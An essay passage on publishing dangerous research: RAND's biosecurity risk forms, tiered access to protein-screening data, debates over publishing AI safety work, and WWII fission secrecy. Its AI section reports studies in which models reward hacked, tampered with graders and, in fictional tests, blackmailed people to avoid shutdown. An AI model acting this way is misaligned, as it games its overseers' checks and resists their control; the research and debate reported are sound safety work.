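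In the summer of 2026 the White House replaced the federal approach with a broader and stricter one, described in the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The new policy seems to cover all pathogens instead of a specific list. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of research, including work on mirror life, and moves reviews from funding agencies to an independent board. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said it could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote the 2018 paper on information hazards, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

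Even this policy probably does not cover most of what worries the Center. It applies to federally funded biology, and the government would need Congress to act before extending it to private research. An institution that produces a desk study on how an attacker might get around a safeguard would still have to judge for itself whether to release it.

### Two forms, filled in twice

Under the framework, every biosecurity project begins with a ten-question form. The lead researcher usually completes it in less than half an hour and sends it to the Center's leaders with the project proposal. The researcher first states whether the project is likely to discover a new type of information hazard, create a new instance of a known one, or make an existing one worse. If the answer is no, the researcher can skip the follow-up questions.

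Researchers who answer "yes" or "maybe" describe the information, who could exploit it, what harm it might do and how severe that harm would be. They also propose ways to reduce the risk and explain how they plan to share their results. A separate part of the form covers benefits, including ones that are unrelated to the danger but would be lost if RAND dropped the project or kept the results private.

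If the leaders approve the project, the team fills in a second form within eight weeks of starting, and no later than the halfway point. By then the researchers should know more about what they are likely to find. The form has 16 questions and takes about an hour. The researchers estimate four probabilities, then answer six questions about how well anyone could prevent misuse, notice it early, limit the damage or trace the culprit. Atanda and colleagues expect that many researchers will not know, so they accept "I don't know" for these six. The leaders are supposed to examine these six answers more closely.

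Before publication the team completes both forms again, and the leaders compare the new answers with the old. This improves on reviewing only the plans because it could catch a surprise like the mousepox result. But by then it is too late to stop the research, so the leaders can only restrict what the team releases.

### From a score to a decision

The probability scale comes from a directive that sets the words US intelligence analysts use for different probabilities. Atanda and colleagues merged its seven ranges into five. A score of 1 covers probabilities up to 20%, 2 covers 20% to 45%, 3 covers 45% to 55%, 4 covers 55% to 80%, and 5 covers anything above 80%. The consequence scale also runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

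The team averages its scores on each scale and converts the averages into two "anchored" scores, which together pick out one square on a five-by-five grid. Each square belongs to one of four risk groups:

| Risk group | May the research go ahead? | What may the team release? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Everything |
| Intermediate | Yes | The results, without hazardous parts such as methods or sensitive data |
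| High | Yes | Nothing publicly; selected people may see the results if they need to |
| Critical | No | Nothing, as the work should not take place |

In the framework's summary, Atanda and colleagues call these categories no risk, some risk, major risk and critical risk. Elsewhere they label both of the top two "major", and in one passage they count only three categories. This is a minor fault, but a procedure meant to make judgements consistent should use the same names for its outcomes throughout.

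The leaders do not have to follow the grid. Atanda and colleagues call the risk group the main consideration but not the only one. They describe their list of precautions, which ranges from doing nothing to a moratorium on the research, as a starting point. Sharing results only with people who need them may protect less than it appears to. One expert on the project's panel warned that it is very hard to control information once the government has it, which complicates the usual advice to tell responsible officials.

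### A giant pumpkin on the grid

Suppose gardening researchers discover an undetectable way to cheat in giant-pumpkin contests. They score the four probabilities 3, 3, 2 and 2, and give the consequences a 2 throughout because a spoiled contest isn't serious. The average probability score is 2.5, which rounds up to 3. Atanda and colleagues place a study with a 3 for likelihood and a 2 for consequences in the intermediate group. The researchers could therefore announce that undetectable cheating is possible but would have to withhold the method.

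A colleague then argues that one of the probabilities is 44%, not 46%. That is below the 45% boundary, so its score drops from 3 to 2 and the average falls to 2.25, which rounds to 2. If the grid treats a pair of 2s as low risk, as such grids usually do, the researchers could now publish full instructions for cheating. The decision would then depend on a difference of two percentage points, which nobody could measure.

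Any system with categories has boundaries like this, and sensible leaders would notice a borderline case if they saw the original answers. It would help if the team also reported the range of scores it found plausible, because leaders would then know that they can't decide a case from the grid alone when its range crosses a boundary.

The lowest probability score causes a more serious problem. Atanda and colleagues point out that it covers chances of both 0.01% and 1%. If cheating would cost the contest's organisers £1 million, the expected loss is £100 at 0.01% and £10,000 at 1%. They warn that the grid can therefore rate an unlikely but severe threat as intermediate when it deserves little concern, and recommend calculating the expected harm directly in such cases.

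The opposite error would matter more. A 15% chance of a catastrophe also scores 1 for likelihood, so it could fall into the same group, where the standard advice is to publish everything except the hazardous details. Most debates about existential risk concern probabilities below 20%. Because the Center studies catastrophes, it should most often need to score unlikely but severe harms, which is where the grid's authors trust the scores least.

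Averaging can also mislead. Suppose the four probabilities describe steps that must all happen before anyone is harmed, and a team scores them 5, 5, 5 and 1. The average is 4, or "likely", but the whole sequence cannot be more probable than its least likely step, which has a probability of at most 20%. The consequence score draws on four of the six questions that researchers may answer with "I don't know", so a score that looks reliable may be based on someone else's guess.

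### Scores without a track record

Nobody can check estimates of research misuse against outcomes the way a weather forecaster can check whether it rained on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Known cases of misuse are rare, and people planning an attack try to hide it. Atanda and colleagues' main example is Al-Qaeda, which used published scientific papers when it tried to develop a biological weapon in 2001. The programme never produced the intended large-scale attack. This one failed attempt shows that terrorists read journals, but a researcher can't use it to choose between a score of 2 and a score of 3.

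Experts do not agree enough to fill this gap. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, includes an account by James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, which makes DNA to order. He and his colleagues had asked experts to review a sensitive report before publication. The reviewers' opinions varied widely, depending on their general tolerance for risk. The most cautious had the most influence, because his team kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied. Diggans also said that nobody could "ground-truth" the concerns, since that would mean making the dangerous thing to see how well it worked.

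At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said that his company's reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. A well-designed form could produce similar agreement, but reviewers who agree on a narrower question can still be wrong.

Diggans nevertheless wanted a shared vocabulary and a structured way to discuss information hazards, so that people "don't talk past each other". RAND's forms can provide both. If one reviewer scores a probability at 2 and another at 4, they can compare their assumptions, and a written record lets a later reviewer see who was too pessimistic. The scores help reviewers find disagreements but do not contain enough information to resolve them, and averaging the scores hides the disagreements.

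### Who checks the Center

The principal investigator identifies possible hazards and helps decide how to share the results. The Center's leaders have the final say and can halt a project at any stage, even if it already has funding. In difficult cases they can convene an independent review entity of RAND staff and outside experts, which the framework also calls a Biosecurity Review Board.

This board has limited independence because the Center's leaders choose when to consult it and it can only advise them. Atanda and colleagues state that all decisions remain internal. However, the board can recommend full publication, so unlike Conjecture's outside reviewers, it could object to needless secrecy.

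The procedure is weakest at its first question. A researcher who sees no hazard answers no, and unless the leaders disagree, no expert reviews the project. Answering yes means more paperwork and may keep the paper from being released, so even an honest researcher has a reason to hope the answer is no. The leaders have a similar incentive because they want funded projects to succeed. A simple remedy would be for the board to check a random sample of the projects for which researchers answered no.

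Atanda and colleagues admit that their approach relies heavily on self-regulation, which "can fall short in preserving biosecurity". They recommend that institutions appoint an official or committee to make sure people submit the forms. They also suggest keeping a log of decisions and reasons, and publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics. Statistics would show outsiders whether the procedure changes anything while revealing almost nothing to an attacker.

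So far there is little evidence that it does. The team searched the literature, consulted RAND experts and tested the questions on invented scenarios. It also did dry runs on existing and ongoing RAND projects, but does not report how many there were, how they scored or whether the exercise altered any of them. There seems to be no public record of a study that the finished procedure cleared, trimmed or stopped. RAND's 2026 guide to mirror life would be an obvious candidate for review, since the framework lists mirror life as a subject that existing rules covered poorly.

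### Letting vetted scientists see the rest

The framework recommends sharing high-risk results with people who need to know, but it gives little guidance on how to choose those people. Microsoft and its partners had to work out how to choose them for the report Diggans described.

In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software DNA companies use to screen orders often missed them. Because the companies could repair their software, the researchers followed the computer-security custom of fixing a flaw before publicizing it. They worked on the problem confidentially for ten months and told the wider industry in about July 2024, once better software was ready. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* appeared in *Science*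 in October 2025.

Before publishing, they consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, which gave contradictory advice. Some advised sharing everything so that people could build defences, while others advised sharing very little. The authors held back some details, but the journal's peer reviewers asked to see them. Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the compromise that *Science* accepted. The paper is public, while a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), keeps the sensitive data and software and gives them to approved researchers.

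Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead, co-wrote both the guidance for newcomers to biosecurity and the *Science* paper. She said on a Microsoft Research podcast that the authors considered how much each piece of material would help an attacker who already had everything that was public. They sorted what they withheld into three tiers. The least sensitive contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds a record of which ones the screening software caught, and the most sensitive contains the computer code.

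Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. Alexanian said the committee should grant access unless it finds a reason to refuse. Applicants without an institution can explain why they have none, and rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them. IBBIS can declassify material when the danger has passed, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed.

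IBBIS resembles the neutral third party that Paul Keim proposed after the botulinum dispute. It is not wholly neutral, because Alexanian helped write the paper and Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. But its committee must give reasons, so it is much easier to challenge than a discoverer who does not reply.

Tiered access did not make this paper more secretive. According to Alexanian, the published version contains a lot of information that the December 2024 preprint left out. Approved scientists can also try to reproduce the results, which helps correct errors, although the nondisclosure agreement may make it awkward for them to explain a mistake in public.

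Withholding the data offers modest protection, because the researchers used freely available AI tools and someone with enough skill could produce similar data without asking IBBIS. It mainly hinders people who would struggle to do that, and there will be fewer of them as the tools become easier to use. Diggans noted that the tools in the study were already two years old when the paper came out, and wanted to repeat the exercise every six months.

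Few discoverers could copy the arrangement on their own, because few have Microsoft's money. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small companies could not afford such systems and that governments would have to help pay. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, wanted scientists with fewer resources to have a say in designing the systems. Several groups are now trying to make tiered access routine. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends it for software that someone could use to design dangerous organisms. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include two RAND researchers, recommends it for sensitive pathogen data.

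Baker and Church (2024), in *Protein design meets biosecurity*, worry about the opposite danger, that scientists will use biosecurity as an excuse not to share new methods. They would rather have DNA companies screen every order and keep a record of what they make, which puts the controls at the point where a design becomes a physical object. Scientists could then discuss most protein designs openly, since a design on a computer cannot infect or poison anyone. But this approach depends on effective screening, so information about how to get past it is among the few things that even an advocate of openness has good reason to restrict.

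## The dispute over publishing AI safety research

IBBIS can withhold protein data from applicants who have no good reason to want it. Screening applicants works less well for an idea about how to understand or control AI, because a single sentence may convey it and the people most likely to use it dangerously work for well-known companies. AI safety researchers have therefore argued for years about whether to publish their work at all.

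### Who gains from a published idea

Much of the theory comes from Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, which treats openness about source code and scientific ideas separately from openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals. His main worry about sharing code and ideas was that it would narrow the gaps between developers racing to build advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer with a year's lead can do this and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind, perhaps to someone less careful. A small lead would also make it harder to adopt a safety measure that makes an AI run a hundred times slower.

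Bostrom also expected openness to speed up AI development, but he thought a small increase in openness would have only a modest effect. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was good because outsiders could contribute to a project's safety work and monitor its plans. This advice is easy to follow only if researchers can tell safety techniques from insights that make AI more capable. Soares kept MIRI's work private in 2018 because he doubted that they could.

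In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, a program that wrote plausible text, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision used an argument from the same field, that defenders need to study a tool that attackers could easily build. Two master's students at Brown University made and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile.

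Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that computer security is a misleading model for AI. They ask whether publishing a finding helps attackers more than defenders. As in the 2018 paper on biological hazards, how much it helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the idea but not to discover it. Who these people are depends on what the researcher releases. Code mostly helps the less skilled, while a trained network helps people who can't afford to train one.

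Defenders must also be able to use the knowledge, and they gain little if they would have had it anyway. Publication helps them more if it prompts many people to look for a remedy, and if an effective remedy exists and is easy to distribute. Software flaws do well on all these counts, for the reasons Jeff Kaufman gave when he compared them with biological ones. Locks do badly on them; when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the system, building by building.

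Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI was often more like the locks, because it can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch people's trust in a familiar voice. Software that detects fakes helps, but their makers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

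They also reject the popular excuse that someone else will soon publish the same idea anyway. If every researcher reasons this way, everyone publishes and the prediction comes true. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right for people who might all follow the same norm. But alignment researchers cannot bind the far larger number of people who build AI, so withholding an idea achieves less when those people are likely to discover it themselves.

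The framework mainly covers deliberate misuse, whereas most alignment researchers worry more about a company building an AI it can't control. An appendix suggests replacing the attackers in the framework with careless developers. The same company may then be both attacker and defender, since it can use one paper to make its AI both stronger and safer. The effect of publishing depends on how much the company uses the paper for each purpose.

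### The case for publishing almost nothing

The most sweeping argument for silence, made on the Effective Altruism Forum, shares a premise with some of Millidge's critics, that an idea useful to both alignment and capabilities researchers does harm if it helps the capabilities researchers more. Its other premises are that almost any method for understanding an AI or making it helpful is useful to capabilities researchers, and that a design for a safe AI may be only a few changes away from a dangerous one. It concludes that researchers should share ideas only with trusted colleagues, and that those who have none should keep their ideas to themselves or stop thinking about AI. On this view, silence would make alignment harder to solve, but that is the lesser harm.

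*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research*, a LessWrong post, quotes a model by Paul Christiano that allows a rough check. Let A be the number of safety researchers as a fraction of all AI researchers. Let B be how much their work speeds up capabilities, as a fraction of what they would achieve if they worked on capabilities directly. Let C be the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. A month of everyone's safety work then advances capabilities by A × B months, and it does more harm than good only if

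A × B × C > 1

Christiano guessed that A was 1% or 10%, depending on the definition of safety research, and that B was about 10%. For the work to do net harm, C would have to exceed 100 if A is 10%, or 1,000 if A is 1%. Someone who thinks the world has very little time left might accept a C well above 1, but a value of 100 is hard to defend.

The weakness of this calculation is that B is an average. One insight as important as those behind today's neural networks could advance capabilities more than thousands of ordinary papers. The model is therefore an argument against withholding research in general, but not against withholding a rare, exceptional result. Researchers would probably notice such a result. One participant in the forum debate argued that a trick that makes training cheaper is worth hiding only after somebody has checked that it works, and that a safety researcher is unlikely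 to run those experiments by accident.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* calls nearly all individual withdrawal from AI work highly counterproductive, including the refusal to publish alignment research. One reason to agree is that most safety researchers outside the large companies don't build powerful AI themselves, so their methods protect nobody until a developer adopts them. They could send their work to developers privately, but those are the companies that might use it to build stronger systems. Keeping the work from everyone else would reduce that danger very little and would exclude most of the people who might find mistakes.

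Some writers reply that the value of a safety technique depends on who uses it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that researchers need to consider who will receive their ideas and what those people will do with them. This concern became more prominent in 2026. Ball (2026), in a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference, warned that people could misuse alignment methods, just as nuclear physics led to bombs as well as power stations. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* questions whether such research lowers the overall risk, and points out that some laboratories test a model for much longer than others before releasing or relying on it.

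These arguments are as much about whether to do the research as about whether to publish it. If a method lets a developer give an AI any goal, secrecy keeps the method from outsiders but not from the developer, who may be the person to worry about.

### Interpretability and shared secrets

Between 2022 and 2024 the dispute centred on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. It looked like pure safety research until the makers of H3, a new design for language models, drew on it. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, safety researchers on Twitter worried that H3 was a capabilities advance that came from interpretability, and this helped prompt the post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. The post concluded that the answer varies from case to case, depending on how much the work helps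 alignment compared with capabilities. A commenter there saw no reason for special caution about interpretability and would hold back a result only if they had a specific suspicion about it.

The commenter who described the alarm thought H3 proved little either way, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks lose out to making the networks larger. But the commenter listed exceptions, such as connections that let information skip a layer, which are now standard. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, reports that long study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates words to one another, has produced numerous fundamental improvements. It urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. The essay presents the prospect of better models as a reason to value interpretability,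 but an advocate of silence would consider it the danger of publishing such work.

Others looked for a compromise between open publication and silence. One proposal was a network across several organisations whose members would share insights freely and promise not to use them to make AI more powerful. In a related discussion, a reader asked how private sharing could work outside a single organisation, and the person who had suggested it had no good answer for independent researchers.

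Another proposal covered cases where people disagree about whether an idea is dangerous. If you hear an idea that a colleague considers hazardous, you would keep it secret even if you think the colleague is wrong. You could speak freely only if you already knew the idea or later found it yourself. Without that exception, a stranger could stop you from ever mentioning birds by declaring them hazardous. The rule would make it safer to confide in people, since telling them a secret would make them no more likely to spread it. But someone who has heard an idea may unconsciously work towards it and then believe they found it independently. One commenter suggested that anyone who would have found the idea within a week should stay silent for only a week, but admitted that this might be hard to apply.

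### When AI systems read the warnings

Developers train language models on text from the internet, including papers and posts about how AI might misbehave. A description of bad behaviour might therefore make a model more likely to behave that way, even if no one misuses it.

In early 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested at Anthropic whether a model trained on documents about reward hacking becomes more likely to do it, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The team used a language model to write two large sets of fictional documents, one claiming that Claude, Anthropic's AI, always reward hacks when it can, and the other claiming that it never does. Both sets discussed reward hacking in general terms without demonstrating it. The team then trained several models further,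 each on one of the sets.

In the main test, the models received slightly leading requests, such as to write a persuasive review of a phone, and another model judged whether they had exaggerated or otherwise cheated. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on the others. In a model from the Claude Haiku family, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% and fell to 2.9%, respectively. One model in the series did not cheat more after training on the documents that said Claude cheats. The team also found that these documents made models more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear about politics, and that attempts to tamper with the tests that graded their code rose from 0.02% to 0.09%.

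Developers normally follow this kind of training with a stage that teaches a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Realistic versions of that stage removed the increase in tampering and nearly all the increase in deception. Small increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some may have been due to chance. In a separate experiment, the team put models that seemed to have recovered into an environment that rewarded cheating. Those trained on the documents about a cheating Claude began to reason about maximising their reward much more often than the others. Later training may therefore hide a tendency without removing it.

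About a week after the results came out, a post about them on the Effective Altruism Forum advised people to keep a description of an AI threat private if it was new, hard to think of or especially horrific, and to keep discussing other threats in public. It also gave reasons not to panic. Most of the change had occurred after about 59 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). That is roughly 44 million words, or almost 9,000 posts of 5,000 words each, all about one danger. Hu and colleagues stressed that they had made the claims artificially prominent by using so many documents and placing them all at the end of the model's initial training. They also warned that future models might change in the same way after much less text.

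Secrecy would hide new threats from independent researchers who might find remedies, and from the public forums where people correct each other. But with this hazard, unlike most, a writer can keep information from machines while still sharing it with people. A programmer for the forum considered letting authors restrict posts to logged-in readers.

Anthropic's published safety research accidentally affected the training of one of its own models. The company had published about 150,000 transcripts from an experiment in which a fictional food company, Jones Foods, supposedly influenced an AI's training. The transcripts entered the training data for a later model, Claude Opus 4, without the instructions that explained the fiction. Early versions of the model sometimes behaved as if Jones Foods had ordered them to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Extra training largely fixed this, and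 Anthropic thinks a wider effect on the model's behaviour very unlikely, but it could no longer reliably use tests based on that experiment. It now adds a distinctive string of characters to transcripts it publishes so that developers can find and exclude them. Anthropic could have taken this precaution and still published the experiment's findings just as openly, though it works only if developers look for the string.

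### Better training data as an alternative to silence

In March 2025 TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, raised the possibility that text already on the internet was having this effect. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, then tested it by training small language models from scratch. They gave one model ordinary web text and removed most material about AI from another's. Two more models received ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. The team then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of situations, offering a good and a bad option each time. These are the rates at which the models chose the bad one:

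| Training text | Situations covered by the invented documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Adding bad examples had little effect, and only in the situations they described. After further training, the model trained on bad examples even behaved somewhat better than the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit of the good examples lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

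The experiment is weak evidence for keeping safety research private. The filter removed science fiction and news reports as well as technical papers, so the results can't show how much safety researchers contribute to the problem. The experiment suggests that a developer can achieve far more by adding good examples than researchers can by withholding bad ones. But the models were small, and they were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

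Filtering also has disadvantages. One commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* agreed that an AI helping to align other systems needs to know how they fail, and suggested editing the dangerous text instead of deleting it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, another commenter argued that a model trained without text about reward hacking may learn worse lessons if it finds a way to cheat during training. One co-author replied that they did not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI. Tice and colleagues still think developers may need to filter out some especially harmful material.

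Two large companies have since tried the idea on stronger models, with different results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, describes training a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same invented documents, which showed AI behaving either well or badly, followed by intensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents changed the model's answers to the original questions in the expected direction, though by less than before. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the good and bad documents had much the same effect overall. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on the bad documents did better.

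In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the models had mostly reverted to expectations from their original training text. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about admirable AI systems, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's shorter account, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, adds that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never blackmailed anyone in this test.

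The experiments differed enough that both results could be right. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, while Anthropic continued with training aimed at harmless behaviour and used different documents. Blackmail was also one of the few tests in which OpenAI's good documents did better than its bad ones.

Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic publicly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues name science fiction as the most likely source, but did not test the effect of safety papers separately. If they are right, most of the harmful text would remain even if safety researchers stopped publishing. Anthropic and OpenAI also published their training methods, including OpenAI's disappointing results, so other developers can use or correct them.

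### AI systems that rediscover ideas

AI systems may also weaken secrecy by doing research. They shift both ends of what Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone, the range of people skilled enough to use a published idea but not to discover it themselves. An AI assistant can help less skilled people apply a published idea, so publication enables more people to use it. It can also help a skilled team discover the idea without the paper, which makes withholding it less effective.

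Suppose 20 laboratories each have a 2% chance per year of finding a withheld idea. The idea has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of staying hidden for a year, and the average time until rediscovery is two and a half years. If AI makes each laboratory five times as likely to find it, the chance that it stays hidden for a year falls to about 12%, and the average time until rediscovery falls to less than six months. This cuts T, the time until rediscovery, by about four-fifths in the formula for the value of silence, (b − d) × T − e.

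If safety researchers also work five times as fast, they could still get as much done in a six-month delay as they used to in two and a half years. The delay would be much less useful for passing new laws or negotiating an international agreement, because AI does not speed up legislatures and diplomats as much.

Withholding research would also delay some developers more than others. The laboratories with the strongest AI and the most computing power would probably rediscover the ideas first, and these are the developers that alignment researchers most want to avoid speeding up. Small groups with little computing power would take longer, but they are less likely to build a dangerously powerful AI.

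## Two older cases whose results can be examined: fission papers and wartime patents

Nobody has measured how long the institutes' withheld ideas stay hidden or what the delay prevents. MIRI's failed project gave outsiders nothing to test, and Conjecture did not say in its retrospective how many secrets it had kept. Two episodes from the Second World War are better documented because the secrecy ended and historians could read the records. In one, physicists tried to withhold research on nuclear fission. In the other, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret.

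People who work on existential risk have already looked to the physicists for lessons. Katja Grace's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), written for MIRI, examined whether Szilárd had really foreseen the bomb and reduced the danger. Ord (2022), at the Future of Humanity Institute, also studied how the bomb came about, and suggested reading its history as an account of "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" rather than as a map.

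### The pact that failed in 1939

In nuclear fission, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus. If each fission releases more than one new neutron, those neutrons can split further nuclei and start a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes how Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted money and thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the form he was then considering.

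News of fission reached New York in January 1939. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, which to Fermi meant playing down an unlikely possibility and to Szilard meant preparing for it. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that some physicists might propose secrecy, and that he would send a telegram if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed with no telegram, Joliot's group assumed Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

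The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to *Physical Review*, an American journal. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication because Szilard and Edward Teller were in the majority. Even after the French report, Szilard wanted to hide how many neutrons each fission releases, since this determines whether a chain reaction can keep going.

On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf telegraphed Paris with a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. A rival American group promised to cooperate, two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr agreed to it, though he doubted it could work.

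Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, his group might also struggle to raise money for developing nuclear power. A science news service had wrongly reported that Americans had announced his group's result in February, so the result already seemed to be public. On 22 April *Nature* printed the group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was higher than the true figure of about 2.5.

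One group had decided for all the others, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. Joliot's reasons were respectable, and like Bohr and Fermi he thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. But his group wrongly believed that physicists everywhere were looking for neutrons from fission. Only Columbia was attempting a similar experiment, and the physicists there were offering to delay publication.

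MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's conclusions, attributes the start of nuclear weapons programmes in several countries to Joliot's publication. Weart is more cautious. He finds that the April paper led British and German scientists to alert their governments, which then began to support research into nuclear energy, and that it may have had a similar effect in the Soviet Union. Holding the paper back would probably have gained only a little time, because the discovery of fission was already public. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, the *New York Times* ran a headline on 30 April that a bit of uranium could wreck New York.

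### How American journals fell silent

Szilard's campaign resumed within a year of Joliot's refusal and succeeded, although MIRI's summary says the refusal largely ended it. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once the war began in September 1939, but those in the neutral United States continued. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy. At one of its meetings, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

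Szilard began with his own work, sending *Physical Review* a paper in February 1940 that argued a nuclear reactor could probably work, and asking the editor not to print it yet. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard recognised that delaying publication was a real sacrifice for physicists who had not yet made a name for themselves, and proposed a fund to compensate them.

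In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn the common form of uranium into a new element that could also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on 15 June *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process. They had not noticed its connection to fission, and they could not have learned of it from Turner's unpublished paper.

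Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin to organise a better system. Breit chaired a small committee on uranium at the US National Research Council. He wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers related to fission before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. He expected to publish everything eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

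Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, although no law required anyone to obey it. The German army was overrunning France at the time, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. APS News (2024) reports that *Physical Review* printed the withheld studies in 1946, after leading physicists debated when to release them.

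### The graphite measurement

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. But George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had rejected secrecy a year earlier, now asked Fermi to keep it private.

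In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, got a much worse result. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better:

| Estimate for pure carbon | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Anderson and Fermi, New York, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe and Jensen, Heidelberg, 1941 | 7.5 |
| American repeat of the measurement, Chicago, 1942 | 4.9 |
| Modern calculation | 3.2 |

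Another German physicist had calculated that a carbon reactor could not work if carbon's absorption cross-section was above 7.8 millibarns. Bothe's figure, uncertain by about 1 millibarn, left almost no margin, so he concluded that carbon was hardly worth considering. Germany turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. If Fermi had published his measurement, Bothe would have had a strong reason to look for a mistake in his own. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

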